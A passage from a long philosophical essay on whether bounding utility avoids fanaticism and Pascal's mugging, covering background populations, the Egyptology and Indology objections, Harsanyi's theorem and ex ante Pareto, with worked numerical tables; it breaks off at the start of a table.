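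Wilkinson uses the objection to argue against people who reject fanaticism. He relies on Background Independence, the principle that if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when the same fixed amount of value is added to every outcome of both. He names expected utility theory with a bounded utility function as one of the views that violate this principle. He adds that people know very little about the remote past, so a theory that makes the right choice depend on it gives them little guidance.

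### A crowded world

The hyperbolic function n/(n + k), with a scale *k* of ten billion lives, shows how large the effect can be. If *b* good lives exist whatever the agent does, adding *m* more raises her utility by

k/(k + b) × m/(m + k + b)

The first fraction is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect her choice. The second is the original function with *k* + *b* in place of *k*. She therefore chooses exactly as she would in an empty world if her scale were larger by *b*, the number of lives in the background.

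| Good lives in the background | Utility of one more life, relative to an empty world | Refusal threshold for a price of 0.001 lives | Ten billion lives for certain, or a 45% chance of a trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10⁻¹³ | certain |
| 10¹¹ | 1/121 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | gamble |
| 10¹⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁷ | gamble |
| 10²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻²³ | gamble |

In an empty world, the certain ten billion lives have a utility of 0.5 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.446. With 100 billion lives in the background, the certain option adds 0.0076 to expected utility and the gamble adds 0.0369, nearly five times as much. The gamble becomes the better option once the background exceeds 2.5 billion lives.

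A large background population can also help the mugger. If Pascal would lose 0.001 lives by paying and thinks there is a 10⁻¹⁶ chance that the mugger will keep his word, he refuses as long as the background holds fewer than about ten trillion good lives. Above that number, he pays if the promise is large enough. The roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived on Earth are too few to change his answer, but a galaxy full of aliens with good lives might be enough.

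A bad background has a stronger effect. Suppose there are 100 billion more miserable lives than good ones in the background, and the agent uses the version of the function with a floor, n/(k + |n|). Her refusal threshold is then 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, about a twentieth of its value with 100 billion good lives. If the surplus of miserable lives is 10²⁰, the threshold is 5 × 10⁻³⁴. She also becomes risk-seeking. She would prefer any chance above 45% of adding 20 billion good lives to the certainty of adding 10 billion, whereas with 100 billion good lives in the background she would need a chance above 54%.

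### When the indifference is real

Beckstead and Thomas argue that if someone could greatly improve the lives of the hundreds of millions of people now in extreme poverty, it would be implausible to call this trivial just because many great things had happened in remote galaxies long ago. Yet in the table, a life saved against a background of 10²⁰ adds only 10⁻²⁰ as much utility as one saved in an empty world.

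Whether this indifference affects what the agent does depends on what she has to give up. If everything she cares about is part of the total, the background can change her choices only when they involve gambles. Her utility always rises with the total, so between certain outcomes she still picks the one with the larger total. For example, she chooses a charity that saves two people over one that saves one, however crowded the universe is, because crowding shrinks the utility of both.

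The agent really is indifferent if saving lives means giving up some other good whose utility doesn't shrink. Suppose she adds two utilities, one for the world's good lives and one for her own comforts, and in an empty world would give up 5,000 dollars of her own spending to save a life. With 100 billion lives in the background, she would give up only about 41 dollars. With 10²⁰, she wouldn't give up five dollars to save everyone now alive, and would do so only if it saved at least about 10¹⁷ people.

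Her response to the mugger also depends on how she counts the price. In the next table, the mugger asks for five dollars, which is worth 0.001 lives in an empty world.

| Good lives in the background | Threshold if the price counts as part of the total | Threshold if the price is a separate good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹³ |
| 10¹¹ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹² |
| 10²⁰ | 10⁻²³ | 10⁻³ |

In the last row, the second agent refuses any mugger she gives less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling the truth, but she refuses because she has almost stopped caring about other people. An impartial agent avoids this by putting everyone's welfare, including her own, into one total. Someone who also values beauty, or keeping promises, for its own sake has to decide whether the same bound applies to those goods.

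The truncated function of total lives stops rising at ten billion. Once the background is above ten billion, an agent who uses this function doesn't care whether she saves a life or lets a billion people die.

### Which functions ignore a fixed background?

An agent with the exponential function, 1 − e^(−n/k), satisfies Background Independence. If *b* lives already exist, adding *m* more raises her utility by

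e^(−b/k) × (1 − e^(−m/k))

The background appears only in the first factor, which is the same for every option. She takes the ten billion lives for certain in an empty world, where they have a utility of 0.63 against 0.45 for the gamble. With 100 billion lives in the background, both numbers shrink by a factor of about 22,000, and she still takes the certain lives. Her refusal threshold for 0.001 lives is 10⁻¹³ in every world. (If she values her own comforts separately, however, that factor of 22,000 doesn't cancel, and she would give up only 23 cents to save a life, where the hyperbolic agent would give up 41 dollars.)

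If an agent maximises expected utility and no fixed background ever changes how she ranks gambles, her utility function must be a straight line or an exponential curve. To see why, suppose we add one good life to the background. Every outcome has a new utility, but she must still rank all gambles as before. Two utility functions rank all gambles alike only if one is a rescaling of the other, so the additional life must multiply every difference in utility by the same positive number, *r*.

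Let the first good life add an amount *a*. The second is like a first life added to a background of one good life, so it adds a × r. The third adds a × r², and so on. In the other direction, the first miserable life takes away a/r, the second a/r², and so on. There are three possibilities, depending on whether r is less than, equal to, or greater than 1.

| Value of *r* | As good lives are added | As miserable lives are added |
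|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | utility rises without limit | utility falls without limit |
| Below 1 | utility rises by at most a/(1 − r) | utility falls without limit |
| Above 1 | utility rises without limit | utility falls by at most a/(r − 1) |

If *r* is 1, every life counts equally, and the function is a straight line. Otherwise the amounts added by successive lives form a geometric series with ratio *r*, and the function is exponential. An exponential function with a scale of ten billion lives has an *r* of about one minus a ten-billionth. When the good is money, economists call the exponential case constant absolute risk aversion, because getting richer never changes which bets a person with this function accepts.

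The table has no row with a limit on both sides, so no utility function with both a ceiling and a floor satisfies Background Independence. The argument assumes that there is no limit to how bad the total can be. If no life could be worse than nothing, an exponential function with a ceiling would also have a floor, which is its value at zero. Russell uses a function of this kind, −2⁻ⁿ for *n* happy lives, to show that arguments from Background Independence to fanaticism need bad outcomes as well as good ones.

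He also proves a version that doesn't assume the agent has a utility function. It replaces expected utility theory with stochastic dominance, a version of the sure-thing principle, and the modest claim that a coin toss between something good and something bad is itself good, bad or neutral. It also assumes that any change for better or worse in one part of the world can be offset by a large enough change elsewhere, which he calls Compensation. These principles and Background Independence imply at least one of Positive and Negative Fanaticism. Someone who wants to refuse both bribes and threats that are very unlikely to be carried out must therefore give up Background Independence or at least one of the other principles.

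### The distant galaxy

An agent with the exponential function is still sensitive to the background if she is uncertain about it and that uncertainty is connected to her choice. Beckstead and Thomas build their main example of "strange dependence on distant space and time" this way. The table below uses numbers chosen for the exponential function with a scale of ten billion lives. The agent chooses between options B and C and can't affect the distant galaxy.

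| | Chance 10% | Chance 10⁻¹³ | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the distant galaxy | 300 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Lives that B creates here | 0 | 300 billion | 0 |
| Lives that C creates here | 3 × 10²³ | 0 | 0 |

C creates a trillion times as many lives as B, with a trillion times the probability, but the agent still chooses B. B creates lives in an otherwise empty universe, so its expected utility is about 10⁻¹³. C creates lives only if the distant galaxy is already full of them, in which case the agent's utility is within 10⁻¹³ of its ceiling. A 10% chance of closing that gap is worth about 10⁻¹⁴.

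An agent with the hyperbolic function chooses C here, because 300 billion lives leave her utility 3% below its upper bound. She would choose B if the distant galaxy and option B each involved 10²³ lives and C still involved a trillion times as many.

A defender of bounded utility can say that B is insurance. Someone who is risk-averse about the total has a reason to prefer adding lives when there would otherwise be none, just as a householder values money more after a fire. This explains why the agent prefers B, but not why the preference is so strong. The agent gives up a one-in-ten chance of an enormous population for a one-in-ten-trillion chance of a much smaller one, even though the choice affects nobody in the distant galaxy.

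### Utopia and its historians

Beckstead and Thomas use another case to show that a bound doesn't stop an agent from betting on tiny probabilities. In Utopia, life is extremely good for everyone. Historians have fairly good evidence that life was just as good in the past, but they can't rule out unlikely conspiracy theories. Perhaps an earlier generation falsified the records to spare its descendants from learning that the past was as horrific as our present. The agent can choose either to modestly benefit everyone alive if the official history is true, or to give a similar benefit to a few people if it is false.

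Suppose ten billion people are alive, the benefit is a tenth of a good life per person, and the few number a thousand. There is a one-in-a-million chance that the official history is false, in which case past suffering cancels out all the good and the total is about zero. Someone who simply counts lives finds the first option ten trillion times as good as the second.

An agent with the exponential function chooses the second option if the official history contains more than about 300 billion good lives. If that history is true, her utility is already so near its ceiling that a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. Her choice can make a noticeable difference to her utility only if the conspiracy theorists are right, so she acts as if they were. The hyperbolic function approaches its ceiling more slowly, so an agent who uses it chooses the second option only if the official history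 contains more than about 3 × 10¹⁶ good lives.

This is a serious objection to bounded utility as a response to fanaticism, because much of the appeal of bounding utility is that the agent can ignore outlandish stories. She can ignore those in which the world might become vastly better, but once the world is good enough, she can't ignore those in which it is already much worse than she thinks.

### Large worlds

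How often these effects matter depends on how large the background population is. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, argue that real background populations are much larger than the present and near-future human population. They think the background population may even be much larger than the population of our entire future light cone, the part of the universe that a signal sent from here today could ever reach.

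They also prove that many theories that don't simply add up the value of lives behave like additive ones when the background is large enough. In their example, ten billion people each have a welfare of 1. We can double everyone's welfare to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. Average utilitarianism recommends doubling, however many new people we could create, because adding them would always leave the average below 1.5.

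If there are also 10²⁰ background people with an average welfare of 1, doubling the welfare of ten billion people raises the overall average by 10⁻¹⁰. Creating 20 billion people with a welfare of 1.5 raises it by the same amount, and creating more such people raises it further. In effect, average utilitarianism becomes a critical-level theory, which adds up the amount by which each new person's welfare exceeds a fixed level, in this case the average welfare of the background.

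This weakens average utilitarianism as a defence against the mugger. With ten billion people and a cap of two good lives on each, its refusal threshold for 0.001 lives was 10⁻¹³. With 10²⁰ people in the background, the threshold is 10⁻²³, because each person's share of the average is much smaller.

The hyperbolic function behaves the same way. A large background makes its effective scale so large that, for any amount of good an agent is likely to produce, her choices match those of someone who counts lives. The exponential function never comes to match counting lives, because its scale doesn't change. Tarsney and Thomas's theorems describe what happens as the background grows while the options stay fixed. For a given background, a mugger can still name a number so large that the hyperbolic agent's ceiling matters, but the ceiling no longer protects her at the odds he needs.

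One complication favours the hyperbolic agent, and it comes from the same source as the trouble in Utopia. She doesn't know how large the background is. Suppose she is almost certain that there are 10²⁰ good lives elsewhere, but thinks there is a 0.1% chance that there are only 100 billion. Losing 0.001 lives reduces her utility far more in the small world than in the large one, and her possible gains are also far larger there. Her decision therefore depends almost entirely on the small world, and her refusal threshold is 9 × 10⁻¹⁵, the same as if she were sure the small world was the real one.

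If Pascal had this utility function and a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ in the mugger's claim, he would pay only if his credence in the small world were below about one in 80 billion. He keeps his money because he acts on an unlikely theory about the size of the universe. Someone who finds the bet on the conspiracy in Utopia ridiculous can hardly accept this as a good reason to refuse.

### Does anyone escape dependence on distant things?

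One reply to Beckstead and Thomas is that unbounded agents have the same problem. Their argument draws on a principle Russell calls Separability, which says that the better prospect here stays better whatever happens in a distant galaxy. It extends Background Independence to uncertain backgrounds. Russell showed with paired St Petersburg gambles that someone who values happy lives without limit can't accept both Separability and stochastic dominance.

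Beckstead and Thomas anticipate part of this reply. They say that modest violations of separability may be acceptable, and that they object to the dramatic ones that timidity requires. Russell answers that if the general principle is false, we should lose much of our confidence in judgments about particular cases, because what is better would then depend in strange ways on distant things.

He also considers Simple Separability, a restricted principle that covers only prospects with finitely many outcomes. It is consistent with stochastic dominance and strong enough to support an argument for fanaticism. But the only justification he sees for it is that distant events are irrelevant if they are the same whatever we choose. That idea also supports the unrestricted principle, which is false for anyone who counts lives in this way.

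Russell's reply shows that a defender of unbounded utility can't claim that distant events never matter, but it doesn't make the two positions equal. An unbounded agent's choices depend on distant events only when they involve gambles with infinitely many outcomes, such as St Petersburg gambles. For a bounded agent with the hyperbolic function, even a choice between ten billion lives and a 45% chance of a trillion depends on them.

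Russell also describes a bounded agent who satisfies Separability in full. Her utility function is the sum of two bounded functions, one for what happens here and one for what happens elsewhere. Distant events then add the same amount to every option's expected utility, so they never affect a choice about what happens here. This works even if the distant events are uncertain, and it avoids the problem of the distant galaxy.

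This approach violates Compensation. Suppose both functions are hyperbolic with a scale of ten billion lives, and each region has 100 billion good lives and so a utility of 0.91. If everyone here died, no improvement elsewhere could make up for it, because the other region can gain at most 0.09. Total utility also depends on where people live. Ten billion people in one region have a utility of 0.5, but five billion in each region have a total utility of 0.67. Someone who thinks a life is worth the same wherever it is lived can't accept this.

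The mugger can exploit the model too. With two regions, the ceiling is 2, but it is hard to see why there should be only two. If every galaxy has its own function, the ceiling rises with the number of galaxies. With 100 billion empty galaxies, the refusal threshold for 0.001 lives is 10⁻²⁴, and the mugger only has to promise to spread his happy people across many of them. To prevent this, the agent would have to give most galaxies a much lower ceiling than her own, so that strangers counted for less because of where they lived.

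### The Indus Valley

Another of Wilkinson's arguments, addressed to people who reject fanaticism but accept Background Independence, begins with uncertainty about the past. Suppose a safe option adds a value *v* for certain and a risky one has a tiny probability *e* of adding a vast amount. Suppose also that the total value of everything else is very uncertain, and that this uncertainty is unrelated to the choice.

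The two options can be compared by how likely each is to reach any given level of total value. The safe option does better if the background falls short of that level by *v* or less, because *v* makes up the difference. The risky option does better if the background falls short by more than *v* and the long shot succeeds. If the probability distribution of the background is spread out widely enough, the first case is less likely than the second at every level. The risky option is then better by stochastic dominance, a principle that bounded and unbounded agents both accept.

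Wilkinson's example of a suitable background is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, whose scale is at least v/e, the amount the mugger asks for divided by the chance that he delivers. The scale is the distance from the centre within which half the probability lies. If the mugger asks for 0.001 lives and has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of delivering, a scale of ten trillion lives is enough. Anyone with that much uncertainty who respects stochastic dominance must pay Bostrom's mugger if the promise is large enough. Half the probability is on worlds whose total is bad, where keeping the promise would add the most utility.

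The next step concerns the Indus Valley civilisation, a contemporary of ancient Egypt about which historians know less. Suppose someone is uncertain only about how well its people lived, and years of research would remove that uncertainty. If she accepts Background Independence and would refuse the long shot in the absence of any background, she knows she will choose the safe option whatever the research reveals. Yet she must choose the long shot today, while still uncertain. Wilkinson calls this inconsistency the Indology Objection and finds it more absurd than fanaticism.

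The objection doesn't affect an agent with both a ceiling and a floor, because she rejects Background Independence. If research showed that the Cauchy background was worth between about −220 billion and ten trillion good lives, the hyperbolic agent would refuse to pay the mugger. If it showed anything better or worse, she would pay. She doesn't know in advance what the research will show, so it is worth doing. Russell notes that any expected utility maximiser with a bounded utility function satisfies the principle behind the objection, which he calls Negative Reflection. It says that if one option would not be better than another whatever the answer to some question, then it is not better before anyone knows the answer.

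She still faces the original Egyptology Objection, and Wilkinson considers her version of it severe. Whether she should pay can depend on what happened in the Indus Valley.

The exponential agent has a worse problem. Her utility is unbounded below, and the Cauchy distribution has so much probability in its bad tail that paying and refusing both have an expected utility of minus infinity. If she responds by ignoring the background, as she can when it is fixed, she refuses the mugger and violates stochastic dominance.

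Russell doesn't think the objection succeeds as an argument for fanaticism, because its premises contradict one another. Stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection together imply that fanaticism is false, because a fanatic can prefer one St Petersburg ticket to another while knowing that she will change her mind once she learns what the first has paid. Lin's money pumps rely on the same fact.

A smaller problem is that the premises rule out options that can't be compared. Suppose neither a mountain hike nor a one-person show is better than the other, even if the hike comes with a sticker. Two plans depend on a fair coin toss. The first gives the hike with a sticker on heads and the show on tails. The second gives the show on heads and the hike without a sticker on tails. By stochastic dominance the first plan is better, since it gives the same chances of the hike and the show, plus a sticker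 with the hike. But it isn't better given heads or given tails, so by Negative Reflection it isn't better overall.

Wilkinson argues in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2024) that the premises of the Egyptology argument can be justified and defended against objections by Russell and Goodsell. Russell holds that the general principles count against fanaticism, that restricted versions of them support it, and that every consistent position is very strange. He does not claim that fanaticism is false.

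### Counting only what one affects

The simplest way to avoid studying Egypt is to leave it out of the total. Beckstead and Thomas mention two ways of doing this and cite earlier work on the problems with each.

On the first, an agent counts only value in her causal future, the part of the world that her actions could still influence. This excludes ancient Egypt, but people who will live later whatever she does are still in the background, and they drop out of it as time passes. Suppose the hyperbolic agent is writing instructions for a successor with the same values, who will choose between ten billion lives for certain and a 45% chance of a trillion after another 100 billion good lives have been lived. Those 100 billion lives are still in her future, so she recommends the gamble. Her successor will not count them and will choose the certain option. They disagree although neither has learned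 anything the other didn't know.

On the second version, the agent applies her bounded function to the difference she makes, not to the total. Her refusal threshold for 0.001 lives is then 10⁻¹³ however many lives the universe contains. Beckstead and Thomas cite objections to this idea that Hilary Greaves and colleagues developed for risk-averse agents, and say these objections apply to all timid views. The following case, in which a coin toss decides whether 20 billion good lives exist in a distant galaxy, shows one problem with this version.

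| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the distant galaxy | 0 | 20 billion |
| Lives that option E adds | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Lives that option F adds | 30 billion | 0 |
| Total under E | 10 billion | 30 billion |
| Total under F | 30 billion | 20 billion |

Under the hyperbolic function, a guaranteed difference of 10 billion lives has a utility of 0.5, and an even chance of a difference of 30 billion has an expected utility of 0.375. An agent who counts only her own difference therefore chooses E. But in total, E leads to an even chance of 30 billion or 10 billion lives, and F to an even chance of 30 billion or 20 billion. F is better by stochastic dominance, and an agent who applied the same function to the total would choose it.

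## Can a cap on total value respect what is better for each person?

Total utilitarians think that all that matters about a world is how well the lives in it go, so it would be odd for them to call a prospect worse overall if it were better for every person it affected. Ex ante Pareto rules this out. It is the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, then it is better overall. "Ex ante" means that we compare the prospects before anyone knows the outcome.

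Utilitarians often use ex ante Pareto against rival views such as egalitarianism. The principle concerns what is better for people, which may differ from what they want. Two people may both want to fight a duel because each is sure of winning, but no single set of probabilities makes the duel a good bet for both. Hong and Russell (2024) point out in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* that such cases don't count against the principle as long as we assess everyone's prospects with the same probabilities.

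An agent who caps total value violates the principle even at ordinary odds. Suppose there are ten billion people and she uses the hyperbolic function, n/(n + k), with *k* at ten billion lives. Option Y gives everyone a welfare of 1, or one good life, for certain. Option X flips a fair coin and gives everyone 2.2 on heads and nothing on tails.

If people should value welfare at its expectation, X is better for each of them, because it gives them 1.1 times the expected welfare of Y. But the agent's utility for Y is 0.50, and her expected utility for X, an even chance of 22 billion lives' worth of welfare, is 0.34, so she chooses Y. She would choose Y however much welfare X gave on heads, because Y already gives her half the upper bound on her utility, and X's expected utility would always be lower than that.

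Bostrom's mugger could also appeal to ex ante Pareto. Paying for the extra happy days is better for Pascal on his own scale, so if nobody else gains or loses, the principle implies that paying is better overall. Anyone who thinks Pascal should refuse because total value has a cap must reject either ex ante Pareto or Pascal's scale.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi published a theorem in 1955 that explains why bending the curve causes this conflict. Kosonen restates its premises in terms of what is good for people:

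- For each person, the ranking of prospects satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so it matches the expected value of some individual utility function.
- The overall ranking of prospects satisfies the same axioms, so it matches the expected value of some social utility function.
- The overall ranking respects ex ante Pareto.

Harsanyi proved that social utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The reasoning has three steps.

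1. If two prospects are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. The social value of a prospect can therefore depend only on the list of expected utilities it gives to individuals.
2. Suppose a coin toss decides between two prospects. Each person's expected utility is then halfway between its values under the two prospects, and so is the social expected utility. The same holds, in proportion, at any other odds.
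3. A rule that turns lists into social values and always respects such mixtures can't bend. It must multiply each person's utility by a fixed weight and add up the results, perhaps with a constant. If everyone counts equally, the weights are equal.

In the example, X is exactly as good for each person as 1.1 for certain. Social utility must therefore put a world where everyone has 2.2 twice as far above nothing as one where everyone has 1.1. The hyperbolic function gives these worlds 0.69 and 0.52, so the first is only about 1.3 times as far above nothing.

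A weighted sum of people's utilities has a ceiling if the population is fixed and each person's utility is bounded. If there are ten billion people, each with a weight of 1, and nobody's utility can exceed 2, the sum can't exceed 20 billion. This ceiling respects ex ante Pareto because it comes from a limit on how good a life can be for the person living it. But if any number of people might exist, the sum has no limit even if each person's utility does. An agent who caps the total anyway, and keeps expected utility theory for individuals and for society, must give up Harsanyi's other premise, ex ante Pareto.

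The same problem arises within a single life. Kosonen cites Broome's version of the theorem, which replaces people with times. It assumes that a prospect that is better for someone at one time, and no worse at any other, is better for their whole life. Given expected utility theory, the utility of a life is then the sum of the utilities of its moments. Anyone who caps the value of a life by letting later years count for less must therefore deny that assumption or another premise.

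Harsanyi's theorem doesn't straightforwardly support unbounded utility either, because one of its axioms, Continuity, implies that utility is bounded when applied to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Kosonen notes that defenders of an unbounded total need a similar argument that doesn't assume Continuity, and cites two attempts at one.

### Kosonen's argument

Kosonen shows that Bounded Expected Totalism, which ranks outcomes by total welfare and caps only the utility used to evaluate gambles, violates ex ante Pareto whatever attitude to risk is right for individuals. Kosonen assumes that welfare has a scale on which we can compare the sizes of gains and losses.

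Suppose that people are neutral about risk to their own welfare, in the sense that one prospect is better for a person than another exactly when it gives them more expected welfare. Broome calls a principle of this kind Bernoulli's hypothesis. The hypothesis is true by definition if we measure a person's welfare by how gains and losses balance in gambles that affect only them.

Where a capped utility function bends, a loss takes away more utility than a slightly larger gain would add. Kosonen imagines that total value is at such a point and that only Alice's welfare is at stake. The agent then refuses some coin tosses between a loss and a slightly larger gain for Alice, even though they are better for her and make no difference to anyone else.

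With *k* at ten billion, this conflict is tiny. If Alice is the only person, has a welfare of 1 and could lose half a good life on a coin flip, the agent refuses the gamble only if her possible gain exceeds her possible loss by less than about an eighth of a second of happiness. The conflict matters much more when many people's welfare depends on the same coin, as in option X.

Someone might reply that people should be risk-averse about their own welfare too. Suppose that a welfare of *w* gives a person a utility of w/(w + 1). Y is then better than X for each person, with an expected utility of 0.50 against 0.34, and the agent also prefers Y. But she agrees with them only because the population happens to equal *k* and everyone shares one coin. The next table shows what happens if we change either condition.

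| Situation | Better for each person if neutral about risk | Better for each person if cautious | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten billion people, one coin for everyone | X | Y | Y |
| Ten billion people, a separate coin for each | X | Y | X |
| One million people, one coin for everyone | X | Y | X |

With separate coins, about half the people win, so the total is almost certain to be very close to 11 billion, which has a utility of 0.52. With only a million people, the total is so far below the ceiling that the agent hardly differs from someone who adds up welfare. Each person faces the same choice in all three rows, but the agent's answer changes, so she disagrees with the neutral people in the first row and with the cautious people in the other two.

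Kosonen's own case allows Alice to be exactly as cautious as the agent would be if Alice were the only person alive, so the two would agree about every gamble in that world. The case then adds many other people, whom the choice doesn't affect. If the coin lands heads, they have very good lives, and if it lands tails, they have neutral lives, which add nothing to the total. Alice gains on heads and loses on tails.

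On tails, Alice's loss reduces utility by as much as it would if she were alone. On heads, the strangers have already brought the total near its ceiling, so her gain adds very little. Suppose the strangers' lives on heads are together worth 100 billion good lives. Under the hyperbolic function, a day of Alice's happiness then adds only 1/121 as much utility on heads as on tails. So the agent won't let Alice risk one day of happiness to win a hundred, even if the bet is good for her by a cautious standard.

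If Alice needs better terms before a bet is good for her, adding more happy strangers produces the same conflict. The argument requires that the bet is better for Alice and that the strangers don't affect whether it is. It doesn't require utility to have a floor. The exponential function does even worse here, because a day on heads adds only about 1/22,000 as much as a day on tails.

The general argument allows people to have any attitude to risk, but assumes that social utility has both a ceiling and a floor. It also uses a slightly different version of the principle: a prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall. Suppose a coin toss would either raise or lower Alice's welfare by the same amount, *d*. Either the toss is at least as good for her as no toss, or no toss is at least as good for her as the toss.

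Suppose the toss is at least as good for Alice as no toss. The agent must then find it at least as good however much welfare the rest of the world contains, so at every level of total welfare, a further *d* must add at least as much utility as the last *d* did. If the first *d* adds *x*, then *n* of them add at least *n* times *x*, so utility has no upper bound. If instead no toss is at least as good for Alice, then by the same reasoning each further loss of *d* takes away at least as much utility as the one before, so utility has no lower bound. An agent whose utility is bounded both above and below must therefore disagree with what is better for Alice at some level of welfare in the rest of the world.

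Kosonen illustrates this with people whose own utility is also bounded in both directions. If Alice is sad in a happy world, gambling is better for her because a gain would matter more to her than further misery, but the agent refuses the gamble on her behalf. If Alice is happy in a miserable world, the agent favours the gamble although the safe option is better for her.

Caution about one's own welfare also causes trouble for total utilitarianism. If each person's utility is w/(w + 1), where w is their welfare, and social utility is the sum of these, then two people with a welfare of 1 each are better than one with 3 and another with 0. This is so even when both outcomes are certain, although the second has more total welfare. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (2021) describes a related difficulty, which is that no way of evaluating people's situations can be rational, respect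 their preferences, and ignore their attitudes to risk in cases without risk.

### Violations without a cap

Ex ante Pareto is also a problem for people who add up welfare without limit. Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, uses a weak relative of ex ante Pareto called Anteriority, which also covers prospects in which different people might exist. According to Anteriority, two prospects are equally good overall if they give each possible person the same chance of existing and, if they exist, the same chance of each level of welfare.

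In one version of the paradox, only Ann and Bob exist, and a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. Under the first prospect, they always get the same welfare. Under the second, one of them gets more than the other, and another fair coin toss determines who gets more.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | … |
| First prospect: Ann and Bob each get | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |
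| First prospect: total | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Second prospect: one gets | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Second prospect: the other gets | 2 | 2 | 2 | … |
| Second prospect: total | 6 | 10 | 18 | … |

Under the second prospect, Ann has a 1/2 chance of being the one who gets 2. Otherwise she gets the larger prize, so she has a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Her chances are the same under the first prospect, and so are Bob's. By Anteriority, the prospects are equally good. But the total is always two units higher under the second, so anyone who ranks outcomes by total welfare and respects dominance must prefer it. This includes an agent with a capped utility function that always rises with the total.

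Goodsell mentions two ways out of this version. One is to deny that total welfare ranks outcomes with the same population, and the other is to hold that there are limits to how good or bad a life can be. Such limits don't help with a second version, in which every life has the same modest welfare and the number of lives varies.

God tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and counts the tosses, *n*. God then presses a red or a blue button at random. A representative of Saturn has set the blue button to create 2ⁿ people on Saturn, and you must set one of the buttons to create 2ⁿ people on Jupiter. If you choose red, exactly one planet gets its people. If you choose blue, either both planets get their people or neither does, with equal probability.

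No possible person's chance of existing depends on your choice. But red gives a 1/2 chance of 2 people, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on, while blue differs only in giving a 1/2 chance of nobody instead of 2 people. If the lives are good, red is better by stochastic dominance. Goodsell concludes that we must reject Anteriority, but suggests that a version restricted to prospects involving finitely many possible people may survive the second case.

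Hong and Russell raise a similar problem for ex ante Pareto itself, using infinitely many people who exist whatever happens. The prizes are equally valuable cakes, so the problem doesn't depend on unlimited welfare. The guests of an infinite hotel are split into a red team and a blue team, and each team is divided into groups of 2, 16, 512, and so on. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. In one game, another fair coin picks a team, and if the first heads comes on toss *n*, everyone in that team's *n*th group gets a cake. In the other game, nobody wins if the first toss is heads, and if the first heads comes on toss *n* + 1, everyone in the *n*th group of both teams gets a cake.

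| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes if one team wins | 2 | 16 | 512 | 65,536 |
| Cakes if both teams can win | 0 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |

Each guest has the same chance of a cake in both games, so ex ante Pareto implies that the games are equally good. Yet the first game always hands out more cakes. Hong and Russell prove a general version of this conflict that applies to many views besides utilitarianism. They find every way of avoiding it radical, including giving up ex ante Pareto. Some philosophers might accept giving it up because they think that what matters is how much happiness there is, and that people are only the places where it occurs.

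These results weaken the case against capping the total, since anyone who ranks outcomes by total welfare and respects dominance must reject unrestricted ex ante Pareto. But capping the total leads to violations in simpler cases. If people should value gambles by their expected welfare, an agent who adds up welfare without a cap satisfies ex ante Pareto whenever there are finitely many people and outcomes, while an agent who caps the total can violate it in a gamble on a single coin toss.

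### Does ignoring small probabilities do better?

Kosonen finds that treating very small probabilities as zero violates ex ante Pareto too. Suppose someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit by the falling bullet is small enough to treat as zero, so firing counts as better for each person. But the bullet will very likely hit somebody, and that probability is too large to treat as zero, so firing counts as worse overall.

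Hong and Russell give a similar example with a benefit. A million people each hold a ticket in a lottery for one cake. If we round a one-in-a-million chance down to zero, the lottery is no better than nothing for any of them, yet someone is certain to get the cake.

Kosonen concludes that ex ante Pareto gives no reason to prefer a bounded utility function to ignoring small probabilities, though the two conflict with it in different cases. Ignoring small probabilities violates it when many people each face a tiny risk, as with pollution or a new vaccine, while capping total value does so when very many people share the same large risk, such as a war or a pandemic that could end civilisation.

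### Caps that respect the principle

Kosonen notes that average utilitarianism avoids the conflict if individual utilities are bounded, because the average is then bounded without any further transformation. But average utilitarianism implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

Hong and Russell discuss another theory that keeps both the cap and ex ante Pareto. It gives each possible person a weight, and the weights add up to a finite number even if there are infinitely many people. If each person's utility lies between 0 and 1, the weighted sum of utilities can't exceed the sum of the weights. Because the theory doesn't apply a curved function to this sum, whatever is better for each person is better overall. The theory can keep both properties because it drops the requirement that everyone counts equally.

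With weights like these, a mugger gains little by promising to help more people, since most of them must have weights close to zero. But a severe drawback is that for any benefit to one person, however small, there is some infinite group of other people whose combined weight is so small that giving all of them the best possible lives would be worth less than that benefit.

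## Where should the bound sit, and is it ad hoc?

Most examples so far have used a scale of ten billion lives, but nothing yet justifies that number. Anyone who relies on a bound to refuse the mugger has to say roughly how high it is and why it isn't a thousand times higher or lower.

Critics on LessWrong think there is no good place to set the bound, because any bound is either low enough to look like scope insensitivity or too high to matter in practice.

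### Is there a middle range?

A commenter on Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma* (2009) suggested that there may be "a happy middle ground" between people's crude, instinctive discounting and no discounting at all. Whether one exists depends on the probabilities of the offers the agent wants to refuse.

Suppose she wants lives to count almost in full even in large numbers, so that a second group of *m* lives counts at least 99% as much as the first. With the exponential function, *k* must then be at least about 100 × *m*. If she also wants to refuse a mugger who asks for 0.001 lives and whom she believes with probability *p*, *k* must be below 0.001/*p*. The next table shows the largest *k* at which she can refuse, and the largest *m* that meets the 99% standard at that *k*.

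| Chance that the mugger delivers | Highest scale *k* | Largest group *m* |
|---|---|---|
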